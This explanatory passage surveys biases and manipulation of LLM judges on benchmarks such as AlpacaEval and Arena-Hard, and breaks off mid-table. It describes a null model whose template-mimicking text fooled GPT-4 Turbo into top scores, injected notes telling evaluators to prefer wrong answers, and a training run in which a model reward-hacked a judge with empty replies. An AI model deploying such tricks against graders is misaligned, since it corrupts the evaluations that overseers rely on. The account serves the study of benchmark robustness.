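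Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, avoided the problem by comparing different judges on the same answer. Eight recent models answered 620 questions that American doctors had submitted to a medical search service. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without being told which model had written them. If the seven other judges put an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it puts it third, the bias is two places. The quality of the answer cancels out because all the judges rank the same text. The average bias was 1.22 places, and all eight models favoured their own answers. Telling the judges which model had written each answer made the bias slightly smaller, so it must have come from something in the text itself.

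Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, got a more mixed result with 20 models and 100 AlpacaEval questions. They used only pairs of answers that two outside judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. They counted how often a model picked its own answer in both orders, then subtracted how often it picked a given answer when neither was its own. The difference ranged from 0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, which favoured itself most, to -0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to reject its own answers. Eight models favoured themselves, nine did the opposite, and three showed no clear bias.

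The two studies used different models and different kinds of question, which may explain part of the disagreement. Yang and colleagues' method also depends on the ratings of two outside judges, GPT-5 and Gemini. If they overrated Claude's answers, pairs sorted as equal would really be unequal, and Claude would seem biased against itself when it was judging accurately. Human experts agreed with the sorting 79.8% of the time, on cases the team had chosen to be difficult.

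A leaderboard can also be skewed when the judge comes from the same developer as one of the contestants. Awuni and colleagues tested this with judges that graded a sibling model and models from other families, but never their own answers. When they compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, they found a bias of 7.6 points for both Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Yi 1.5, from the Chinese company 01.AI. Comparing how often each judge supported its sibling with how often it supported the other models gave misleading figures of 16 points for Qwen and -0.4 for Yi, because Qwen's answers were the best in the study and Yi's the worst.

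The average across the four families was 6.7 points. Eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in a top ten from AlpacaEval's length-controlled leaderboard were smaller than that, with a median of 1.09 points. Awuni and colleagues did not rerun AlpacaEval, so the comparison shows only that a bias of this size could matter there.

Familiarity is a likely cause of judges' preference for answers from their own model family. A language model can calculate how predictable a text is, and the judges assigned words in their own family's answers about twice the probability of words in other families' answers. When the researchers controlled for predictability, the family effect shrank by 61%. This would support the suggestion by Xwin-LM's developers that a judge favours models trained on its own answers, although Awuni and colleagues did not test such models.

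Self-preference does not always change a ranking. Dubois and colleagues had three judges score the same five models on AlpacaEval. Mistral Large gave itself 45.5%, while GPT-4 Turbo gave it 32.7% and Claude 3 Opus 28.2%. All three judges still ranked the five models in the same order, because Mistral Large also gave the other models high scores and the gaps between most of the five were large enough. Scores at the top of a leaderboard are usually much closer, so self-preference could change the order more easily there.

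### Length

Length bias, also called verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers even when they are no better. Zheng and colleagues took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original, so that five points became ten. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in only two.

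GPT-4 was less easily misled by plain repetition, but its successor still favored detailed answers. Dubois and colleagues changed one sentence in the instructions to GPT-4 Turbo, which is both the judge and the baseline in AlpacaEval 2.0. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was told to be as concise as possible while still answering the question, and 64.3% when it was told to "Answer with as much detail as possible". The model was the same each time, so the benchmark, which is meant to compare models, measured a difference in instructions.

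Weaker models could also move up the ranking this way. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 normally scored 15.7%, just behind the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at 15.8%, but Claude 2.1 scored 24.4% when instructed to give detail.

Recent judges differ in how they treat length. Soumik tested judges on answers that a model had padded with filler. On a scale where positive numbers mean a preference for the longer version, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.40, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.24, GPT-4o -0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 -0.12. When the longer answer was more complete, all five judges chose it at least 88% of the time. In *PRIMEAPE*, GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers 11.3 points more than people did, while two small models favoured them slightly less than people did. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a test of judges that also read images, reports that padding swayed them more than changing the order of the answers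 did.

The 2026 judge models in Lukassen and colleagues' study marked down padded answers. When the better of two answers contained filler, between 10 and 19 of 100 verdicts turned against it, despite an instruction in the prompt to ignore length. Not every judge still favours longer answers, then, and a benchmark that switches to a newer judge may start to penalise them.

### How the length correction works

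Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They could not simply cut or stretch the answers, so they estimated the result with a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. For a tested model m, a baseline b and a request x, it predicts

chance that the judge prefers m's answer = logistic(θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x),

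where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). This function turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, positive numbers become more than 50%, and negative numbers become less. The number inside the brackets is the log-odds, and it has three parts:

- The model term, θ_m − θ_b, measures how much better or worse the model is than the baseline, apart from the other two effects.
- The length term, φ · tanh(d / s), measures the effect of length. Here d is the length of the model's answer minus that of the baseline's, s is the typical size of that difference (its standard deviation), and φ measures how strongly length sways the judge when it compares these two models.
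- The instruction term, (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x, allows for the fact that some requests are harder for the baseline than others. A model may do especially well on the requests where the baseline is weak.

The tanh function makes the effect of extra length level off. Its value is 0.76 for an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and 0.96 for an answer two standard deviations longer, and it never goes above 1. Doubling the length of an already long answer therefore adds very little.

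To correct for length, the program sets the length term to zero and recalculates the probability. Suppose that on some request the model term is -0.4, the length term is 0.8 and the instruction term is zero. The log-odds are 0.4, so the judge should prefer the model's answer about 60% of the time. Without the length term, the log-odds are -0.4 and the probability falls to about 40%, so the judge favored the model's answer only because it was longer.

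On another request, the same model might give a short answer to a question that the baseline handles badly. Adding an instruction term of 0.5 and a length term of -0.3 to the model's own term gives log-odds of -0.2, or a probability of 45%. Removing the length term raises it to 52%. Over these two requests, the average falls from 52% to 46%. The length-controlled win rate is the corrected average over all 805 requests.

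The program fits θ, φ and ψ to the judge's verdicts separately for each model, so adding a new model does not change the scores of older ones. Only the difficulty values γ are shared, and the developers estimated them once from all the models together. The baseline still scores exactly 50% against itself, and swapping the two models still turns a win rate of 40% into 60%.

Because the program estimates φ from the verdicts, it can also correct for a judge that prefers short answers. In that case φ is negative, and removing the length term raises the scores of models that write long answers.

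### What the correction changed

After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% when it was told to be concise to 51.6% when it was told to be detailed. The table gives several models' win rates under the two instructions and the gap in points between them.

| Model | Raw win rate, concise to detailed | Gap | Length-controlled win rate, concise to detailed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
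| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 to 64.3 | 41.4 | 41.9 to 51.6 | 9.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 to 24.6 | 10.9 | 23.0 to 23.2 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 to 23.2 | 13.8 | 21.6 to 33.8 | 12.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 to 24.4 | 15.2 | 18.2 to 30.3 | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 to 12.8 | 5.4 | 15.8 to 22.0 | 6.2 |

The correction worked very well for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral, but less well for the others. The gap between the concise and detailed versions of the June 2023 GPT-4 shrank only from 13.8 points to 12.2, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it grew slightly. Dubois and colleagues measure the spread relative to each model's average score. That figure fell from about 25% to 10%, partly because the correction raised the averages. Some of the remaining gap may be legitimate, since a model that has to be brief may leave out something useful.

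The rise in rank correlation with Arena, from 0.94 to 0.98, is weaker evidence, because it could be due to chance and because human voters also respond to length and formatting.

Correcting for length moved concise models up the leaderboard and wordy ones down. The June 2023 GPT-4, whose answers average 1,140 characters against GPT-4 Turbo's 2,049, rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. A model that the company Snorkel AI built from an open Mistral model, whose answers average 2,616 characters, fell eight places as its win rate dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%. Most of the models that lost the most had been trained on human feedback, which often teaches models to write more.

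### Cheating the correction

A correction that helps short answers gives developers a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues showed this by cutting nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters. They left intact only the answers that were much better than the baseline's and about the same length. The cut answers lost, and the raw win rate was 3.7%. But because the model lost when its answers were short and won when they matched the baseline's length, the regression attributed the losses to length and estimated a win rate of 25.9% at equal length.

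The safeguard is a penalty on large values of φ, so the program attributes poor results to the model's quality before attributing them to length. This reduced the cheating model's score to 12.2% and hardly affected honest entries. It only partly solves the problem, because 12.2% is still more than three times the raw figure, and even null models, which return the same text for every request, can score higher after length control.

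The team also compared their method with two simpler ones that other users had suggested. The length-balanced win rate averages the results separately for requests where the model's answer was longer than the baseline's and those where it was shorter, then gives the two averages equal weight. The length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length.

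| Method | Correlation with Arena | Spread between concise, normal and detailed prompts | Points gained by cutting answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

Length control performs best on the first two measures, but normalisation is harder to game. Dubois and colleagues chose length control partly because its result can still be read as a win rate.

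### Is equal length a fair comparison?

Longer answers often contain more information, which readers may want. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, therefore argue that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable. They divide an answer's quality into desirability, which covers things like correctness and consistency, and information mass, the amount of information it contains. They think length sways judges mainly because longer answers tend to contain more information. Pasting the same answer three times made it longer without adding information, and the judge preferred the original.

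A prompt that asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate on AlpacaEval from 50% to 70.16%. Its length-controlled win rate was 49.37%, which suggests no improvement, but human judges preferred the new answers to the baseline's 66.7% of the time.

Their alternative, AdapAlpaca, matches the lengths before the judge sees the answers. GPT-4 Turbo wrote five reference answers to every request, one for each 200-word band up to 1,000 words. The judge compares a model's answer with the reference from the same band, so a 300-word answer is compared with a reference of 200 to 400 words. The team collected human votes on both kinds of comparison for three versions of GPT-4 Turbo.

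| Instruction to GPT-4 Turbo | Human votes, ordinary baseline | Length-controlled win rate | Human votes, matched lengths | AdapAlpaca win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.81 | 35.16 | 29.56 | 28.44 |
| Be detailed | 61.61 | 54.13 | 56.02 | 55.36 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.70 | 49.37 | 58.88 | 57.81 |

The length-controlled win rate estimates what would happen if the answers were the same length, so it is fairer to compare it with the human votes on matched answers, in the third column. Hu and colleagues instead compare it with the votes in the first column, where the answers differed in length, and conclude that length control is badly out of line with human preferences, by as much as 24 points. Against the matched votes, the gaps are 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points. The last is still a real problem for length control. People preferred the answers from the improved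 prompt even when the lengths matched, and the regression had removed that gain along with the effect of length. It cannot easily separate extra words from the useful content that comes with them.

AdapAlpaca has weaknesses too. A 700-word reference answer to a simple question must contain padding, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that stretching or shortening an answer may change its quality. Their human comparison covers only one model with three prompts. The method also needs a new set of reference answers for every baseline, whereas the regression can be applied to existing verdicts.

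Both methods compare answers as if they were equally long, so they give no credit for choosing the right length. A good assistant gives a one-line answer to a simple question and a page to a complicated one, and a user would notice the difference. The raw win rate gives credit for this, but it also rewards models that write a page every time. Which figure is more useful depends on whether the reader wants to compare the content of the answers or the experience of using the model.

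Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Hu and colleagues also used AdapAlpaca to check how much of this method's benefit came from longer answers. The method raised the win rate of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and by 7.0 points on AdapAlpaca, so longer answers had exaggerated the improvement but did not account for most of it.

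### Biases that the correction leaves in place

Length control removes only the effect of length. Dubois and colleagues point out that the same regression could include other features, such as the presence of lists, and Arena-Hard's developers have made a similar adjustment for formatting. But someone first has to suspect that a feature sways the judge and find a way to measure it. Characters and headings are easy to count, but there is no obvious way to measure an angry tone.

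Self-preference is even harder to correct for. AlpacaEval has only one judge, GPT-4 Turbo. If it favours a certain model, it probably does so on most requests, so the regression can't distinguish this favour from quality. The favour is then included in the model term, which the correction keeps. Detecting it takes several judges from different families, as in the experiments by Awuni and colleagues. The choice of judges then matters too. Compared with a panel that gave all four families equal weight, other panels changed the result of 18.5% of the comparisons.

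A better prompt can reduce self-preference without adding judges. Yang and colleagues had each judge choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average among the models with a strong bias.

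## Can a model that ignores the question reach the top?

Length, tone and formatting sway a judge that is comparing two genuine answers. A cheater could go further and submit answers that have nothing to do with the questions. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested whether this could win first place on AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. The publicity that comes with a first place gives developers a motive to try. (The first author, Xiaosen Zheng, is not the Lianmin Zheng of the MT-Bench paper.)

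### The experiment

The model tested was a null model, a few lines of code that return the same text, such as "Pick me!", for all 805 AlpacaEval requests. The team did not ask people to judge such replies but assumed that people would never prefer them. This assumption seems safe, and if it holds, any score above zero is the judge's mistake.

The cheater could query the judge model, as any paying customer can, and could read the published template into which each benchmark puts the request and the answers, but could not see the test requests. This made the task harder than it would be in practice, since AlpacaEval's requests are public. Because the cheat worked without them, keeping the requests secret, a common remedy for leaked questions, would not have stopped it. The judge for all three benchmarks was the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo.

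As a control, the team had ChatGPT write persuasive replies. One claimed to be accurate, relevant and complete, with a tick next to each criterion. Another praised its own clear structure, and a third told the judge to ignore its instructions and name a particular winner. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, these replies had length-controlled win rates between 0.0% and 0.6%.

The judge reads the instructions, the request and both answers as a single stretch of text, separated only by headings and punctuation. The text that worked imitated this layout, so the judge misread where the answers began. It worked whether the null model's answer came first or second, so AlpacaEval's random ordering gave no protection. The team wrote a first version by hand for each benchmark, then used an automatic search to refine it on a few requests from an unrelated public collection: ten for AlpacaEval, eight for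 Arena-Hard and four for MT-Bench.

The table compares the null model with the best verified scores before October 2024.

| Benchmark | Best verified model | Null model, handwritten text | Null model, refined text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate in % | 57.5 | 76.8 | 86.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw win rate in % | 51.3 | 59.5 | 76.9 |
| Arena-Hard, score | 82.6 | 67.2 | 83.0 |
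| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 8.96 | 7.75 | 9.55 |

The null model's lead was clearest on AlpacaEval, where it finished 29 points ahead of the best verified model and also beat the best unverified entry, which had 78.5%. On Arena-Hard it led by 0.4 points, which is less than the margin of error, so it tied for first place. It did so even though Arena-Hard's judge writes its own answer before it reads the contestants' answers.

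The MT-Bench comparison is less exact because the null model's 9.55 covers only the first turn of each conversation instead of both. Even so, the judge gave nearly full marks to a text that answered none of the questions.

### Why length control made it worse

On AlpacaEval, the correction for length raised the null model's win rate from 76.9% to 86.5% because the model's responses are short. On Arena-Hard, for which the paper gives lengths, its responses averaged 205 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 662 for the best verified model. The regression behind the correction treats short answers as disadvantaged, so when they win, it predicts that they would win even more often at equal length.

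That is reasonable for an honest model that writes concisely. But the null model did not win because of its answer's content, and a longer version would not have answered the question either. The handwritten text gained even more from the correction, 17.3 points, compared with 6.2 for the best verified model. Dubois and colleagues had added a penalty to limit such undeserved gains, but it did not prevent these.

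### Other judges and real answers

Zheng, Pang and colleagues repeated the AlpacaEval test with two free Llama 3 models as judges. The 70-billion-parameter model agreed with the majority of human annotators 68.8% of the time, about as often as GPT-4 did. The 8-billion-parameter model agreed 56.0% of the time.

The handwritten text failed with both, scoring 0.4% with the larger judge and 2.9% with the smaller. The team suspects these models are worse at following instructions and therefore harder to mislead with false ones. After a longer automatic search, again without the test requests, the null model scored 95.1% and 95.4%. A judge that resists one fixed text may therefore fail against a text tuned to it.

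The team also attached the cheating text to real answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model's length-controlled win rate rose from 30.5% to above 90% with the larger judge, and from 48.1% to above 90% with the smaller. Attaching the text to real answers is closer to what a real cheater might do, because each submission would still contain an answer to the question.

### Two defences that failed

A benchmark could keep its judge's exact form secret and publish only a reworded version. To test this, the team had ChatGPT rewrite AlpacaEval's form in four ways, tuned the cheating text on the rewrites, and tried that text on the official form. With the smaller Llama 3 judge, the null model scored 92.1%, only about three points less than when the team tuned the text on the official form. Light rewording is not enough to prevent this kind of cheating, though a form with a very different structure might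 work better.

The other defence was a filter that rejects odd-looking text based on its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a passage. The team set the limit at the highest perplexity among GPT-4 Turbo's answers, so the filter would never reject the baseline. The handwritten text stayed under the limit, and its 76.8% win rate would still have put it above every verified model.

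### What the result proves

The study shows that a model can get a very high score on these benchmarks, with this judge, without answering the questions or even reading them. The published correlations with human votes come from models whose developers were, as far as anyone knows, submitting genuine answers. They therefore provide little evidence about how well the scores would match human votes when a submission is designed to deceive the judge.

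The study does not prove that any published ranking is wrong. It identifies no leaderboard entrant who used the trick, and anyone who read one answer would spot it. A maintainer who reran the null model would also notice that it gave the same reply 805 times, but AlpacaEval's maintainers offered such reruns only to the top five. Zheng, Pang and colleagues warn that a determined cheater could have a language model write less conspicuous text, though they did not try this. They also acknowledge that their method relied heavily on handwritten text and might not work on other benchmarks.

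The judge's age is another limitation, since much stronger models than GPT-4 Turbo are now available.

### Do newer judges resist?

The best current models resist simple attempts to influence them. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, took 300 pairs of answers from JudgeBench and LLMBar and added a note to the wrong answer in each pair, telling the evaluator that the answer had been checked and should win. The note reversed 2.3% of the correct verdicts by Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, 2.3% by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (1.1% when the model reasoned first) and 0.4% by Claude Opus 5.5. Haiku's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1%, which suggests that it counted the note against the answer.

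Some cheaper judges did much worse. The note reversed 77.3% of the correct verdicts from a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Among 14 typed decision models, the figure ranged from 0.0% to 49.0%. Switching to a cheaper judge may therefore make a benchmark easier to manipulate, depending on the judge.

Two features of the test made it easier for the judges. The prompt included an instruction to ignore claims about grading, which AlpacaEval's form lacks. The notes were also fixed texts, whereas the null model's text was optimized by a search against its judge. It is unclear whether a similar search would succeed against the 2026 models.

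Older judges were easier to influence, even with fixed texts. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that commands and misleading passages hidden in answers succeeded 25.3% to 45.7% of the time against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

Judges that rate one answer at a time, as in MT-Bench, may be easier to manipulate than those that compare two. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, tested 15 ways of manipulating a judge's verdict on deliberately poor answers, including the null-model team's method. The most effective combined several simple tricks. In a translation test with four judge models, it raised the scores of 94.6% of the poor answers. When the judges had to choose between the poor answer and a good one, they failed to choose the good one 51.1% of the time.

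In a comparison of ten judges, GPT-5 raised its score in 82.8% of cases, but the average rise was only about 1.2 points out of ten after allowing for real changes in quality. That could still matter on a leaderboard, since GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were about one point apart in the original MT-Bench results, but poor answers have more room to rise than good ones. OpenAI's free gpt-oss-120B did worse, with an average rise of about 2.6 points overall and 8.6 points for one of the manipulations. Judges that reason at length before answering were not consistently harder to manipulate.

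The wording of the judge's form also matters, but no form in the study was best for every judge. With Arena-Hard's wording, one manipulation made a small Mistral model miss the good answer 96.3% of the time, versus 37.5% with a plain form. The same manipulation never worked on a small Llama model with Arena-Hard's wording, but succeeded 73.3% of the time with a form from Google. Li, Xu and colleagues then improved the Arena-Hard form piece by piece and cut the Mistral model's failure rate to 14.2%.

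Their tests of defences help explain why the null-model team's filter failed. In the translation test, manipulation succeeded about 60% of the time without any defence. A perplexity filter cut this to 27.7% but accepted only 43% of honest answers. Screening by a second language model reduced manipulation about as much and accepted 67%. Adding warnings or clearer dividing marks to the form left honest scores almost unchanged but did not reduce manipulation. A filter that accepts every honest answer is likely to let some cheats through, but a leaderboard cannot use a filter that rejects a third of honest answers.

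A follow-up message can also change a judge's verdict. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini judge 100 pairs of answers from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. The verdicts were stable when they repeated the question, but 49% flipped when a follow-up message argued for the other answer. This doesn't affect the standard benchmarks, which ask the judge only once, but it would affect a system that let contestants argue against a verdict.

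### Empty answers without a cheater

A judge model can reward an empty answer even when nobody is trying to fool it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that went wrong in this way. The model was trained on questions with known answers, and a judge model, Qwen2.5-72B, was supposed to reward replies that matched the correct answer. The model's replies shrank to phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept marking them correct.

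The team then gave ten such replies, including a single colon and a blank space, to a range of judges. Each judge received the correct answer and only had to check whether the reply matched it. The table shows how often the judges marked a reply as a match, on average and for the worst combination of reply and question set.

| Judge | Average, % | Worst case, % |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
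| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Judge trained to resist (7 billion parameters) | 0.1 | 2.9 |

The last judge is the team's own, trained on 160,000 ordinary examples plus 20,000 replies that the team had cut off after the first sentence and labelled as wrong. It agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did, so the extra training did not make it too strict. Asking a judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five attempts was less reliable. This lowered the average error of Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised that of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%.

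These replies would probably not do well on AlpacaEval, where an answer has to beat GPT-4 Turbo's and even elaborate self-praise won less than 1% of the time. The finding matters more for tests where a judge marks each reply as right or wrong.

Faulty grading software can have the same effect. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a test in which an AI agent had to summarise a book chapter. The agent opened the file and stopped without writing anything. The grading software marked the submission as invalid but still gave it a perfect score.

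## Can a model be trained to the test?

The null model won without answering any questions. Developers with a working model can raise its score in less obvious ways, most of which break no rules. The table lists four of them.

| Practice | How it raises the score | How people treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Training on leaked test questions | The model has practised the exact questions | A fault, often accidental, that careful developers filter out |
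| Training on data from the same source as the test | The model has practised very similar questions | Allowed, but disputed |
| Training on the judge's own preferences | The model learns what the grader likes | Open, and described in papers |
| Combining many answers, or picking the best | The entry beats what its model usually writes | Accepted if the entry is labelled |

Testing several unreleased versions of a model on Arena and publishing only the best is a separate matter, which depends on Arena's own rules.

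### Leaked test questions

Contamination means that test questions have ended up in a model's training data. If a test has an answer key, the model can memorise the answers. AlpacaEval has no answer key, so a leaked request helps a model less, but training on a strong reply to that request still prepares the model to answer it.

Many leaks come through logs of real conversations. *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on a family of open models, lists public training sets that overlap with well-known tests. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chatbot conversations, overlaps with 46.5% of AlpacaEval's requests, or about 374 of the 805, and with 17.7% of HumanEval, a programming test. People like to try benchmark questions on chatbots, which would explain the overlap. AlpacaEval also took some of its requests from the public Open Assistant collection, and a later release of that collection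 overlaps with 18.3% of the test.

ShareGPT, a set of conversations that ChatGPT users made public, overlaps with 19.2% of AlpacaEval. Xwin-LM's developers took much of their training material from ShareGPT, so their model may have been trained on some of the test requests. They used only part of ShareGPT, and it is unclear how many test requests that part contained.

The Tülu 3 team left all three collections out of its training data. The usual remedy is to compare every training prompt with every test prompt. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a check of 12,999 training prompts against five tests, including IFEval and the second version of Arena-Hard. The researchers removed a prompt if it matched a test prompt exactly, or if the two shared both a run of words and a specific detail such as a title or a name. This removed 27 prompts, none of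 which came from IFEval or Arena-Hard.

Such a filter removes copies of test questions but deliberately keeps prompts that only ask for the same type of task, since otherwise it would remove almost every writing prompt. A developer can therefore pass the check and still train on questions very close to those on the test.

### Data from the same source as the test

Companies whose models answer prompts on Arena can see what its visitors ask. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper led by researchers at the AI company Cohere, analysed 197,217 prompts that Cohere received from Arena between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates shrank a month's prompts by 20.1% on average. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

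Arena's visitors also favor particular topics, so a company that knows past prompts can prepare for future ones. A published sample of 33,000 Arena conversations contains dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mention Chaucer.

To estimate how much this knowledge helps, the team trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model. The copies differed only in the share of their training data that came from Arena, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. The rest came from Cohere's private mix of instruction-following, multilingual, mathematical and programming data. The team then had GPT-4o compare each copy's answers to Arena-Hard's 500 prompts with those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a free Meta model of similar size. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to check whether the gains carried over.

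| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard, % | MMLU, % |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate more than doubled, and the model went from clearly losing to matching its opponent. The team did not try to optimise the recipe, so a company that did might gain more.

The researchers concluded that the gains are specific to Arena, because MMLU scores did not improve. MMLU is a weak test of that conclusion, since practice in conversation teaches a model few new facts. A model that had become better at helping people probably wouldn't have improved on MMLU either. The copy without Arena data may also have had less practice with open-ended requests of any kind. A better test would have people compare the three copies on requests from outside Arena.

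Arena objected to the experiment on different grounds, replying that Arena-Hard is a static set of 500 prompts scored by a machine judge without human votes, so a 112% gain there does not show that a model would gain on Arena itself. This is correct, since nobody entered the three copies on Arena. But the researchers had described the 112% as a gain on Arena-Hard, and they had a good reason to use that test. Arena's operators, LMSYS, built it, and its ranking of models closely matches the one from human votes.

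But that match may not hold for a model trained on Arena data. GPT-4o could rate such a model higher or lower than voters would. The experiment therefore shows a large gain on Arena-style prompts with a machine judge, but not how many Arena points that gain would be worth.

The team thought it likely that companies already use their Arena data this way, but had no direct evidence. There is documented evidence for IFEval, whose 25 constraint types are public. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) cites NVIDIA's technical report on Nemotron-4 340B, which describes creating training examples by attaching IFEval's constraint types to new instructions. Because the prompts were new, this is not contamination in the narrow sense, but the examples trained the model only on the skills that IFEval checks.

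### Training on the judge's preferences

Xwin-LM is the clearest documented case of judge-matched training, in which the model that grades the test also supplies the training signal. Its reward model learned from GPT-4's choices. Ni and colleagues had Xwin-LM write 64 answers to each prompt in a new set and ranked them with the reward model. They then trained Xwin-LM first on the top-ranked answers and then on pairs of better and worse ones.

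The reward model lets developers apply GPT-4's preferences to millions of answers without paying to run GPT-4 on each one. It also imitated GPT-4 well. When the team used it to pick the best answer from a set, the picks won more often on AlpacaEval as the set grew from 2 answers to 64.

Training on the top-ranked answers raised the 70-billion-parameter model's win rate from 92.5% to 95.8%, and the last step raised it to 96.9%. In the same table, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 93.4% and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 93.8%.

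On MT-Bench, however, the final Xwin-LM scored 7.90, behind GPT-3.5 Turbo (8.39) and GPT-4 (9.18). GPT-4 judged both tests, so having it as the judge cannot fully explain Xwin-LM's lead on AlpacaEval. The type of question must also matter, because learning GPT-4's preferences did not make Xwin-LM good enough at MT-Bench's harder tasks.

Tatsu Lab warned on AlpacaEval's web page that GPT-4 and Claude may favour models trained on their outputs, but still listed such models. A developer does not need to train with the benchmark's own judge to score well. Snorkel AI, whose model later fell eight places when AlpacaEval controlled for response length, wrote that PairRM, a ready-made general-purpose reward model, was enough for a strong result because the benchmark is itself general-purpose. In a later post, the company told readers that they would no longer see it at the top.

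### Many answers, one submission

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer on one try and a poor one on the next. A developer can exploit this by having the model answer several times, then selecting the best answer or merging the answers into one. The leaderboard score then measures the model combined with this procedure, even though the model itself is unchanged.

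Entries like this were common on AlpacaEval. *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (2024) reproduces the leaderboard from May 2024. A system that paired GPT-4 Turbo with Aligner, a small model that revises other models' answers, ranked first with 58.3%. GPT-4 Turbo alone scored 55.0%. Storm-7B appeared twice. It scored 48.9% with its ordinary settings, below the baseline's 50%, and 51.8% with beam search, which here developed ten versions of an answer at once and kept the most probable.

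Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) took first place with a merging method called Self-MoA, described in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*. A model with 9 billion parameters wrote four answers to each request, then read all four and wrote a final one. This raised its length-controlled win rate from 76.7% to 78.5%. The best unverified entry that the null model beat also scored 78.5%, so it is probably the same system. The gain was much larger, from 53.1% to 65.7%, when a weaker model wrote six answers and a different model merged them.

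The method also helped on tests with an answer key, where style does not affect the score. Using the strongest of three small models for each subject, it raised accuracy from 66.2% to 69.0% on a corrected version of MMLU, from 49.5% to 52.6% on a test of reasoning about programs, and from 69.6% to 69.8% on competition mathematics. These gains are smaller, but they show that merging can make answers more accurate.

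Such an entry is acceptable if it is clearly labeled, but the comparison is still uneven because the system needs five model runs per question and most rivals need one. A user who downloads the 9-billion-parameter model and runs it once per question gets the version that scored 76.7%.

Ni and colleagues found that ordinary training barely improved the best of 64 answers from Xwin-LM, while its single answers improved steadily. In their account, training mostly taught the model to produce more reliably the answers it could already produce occasionally. Sampling many answers and choosing the best has a similar effect at the time of use, but takes more computation per question.

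### New constraints

IFEval's rules are easy to check and to train on. By 2025, models as small as 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on it. Pyatkin and colleagues wanted to know whether such models could follow precise instructions in general or only the 25 types in the test.

IFBench has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint, each of which a short program can check. The constraints came from people's reports of what they had tried on chatbots and from the researchers' own list of basic skills. One requires two statements for every question in the response, and another requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. The researchers attached the constraints to unpublished requests from real users, and annotators checked that each constraint suited its request.

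GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B all scored below 50%. The table gives exact scores for three smaller open models, before and after the team trained them on checkable constraints.

| Model | IFEval before, % | IFBench before, % | IFEval after, % | IFBench after, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
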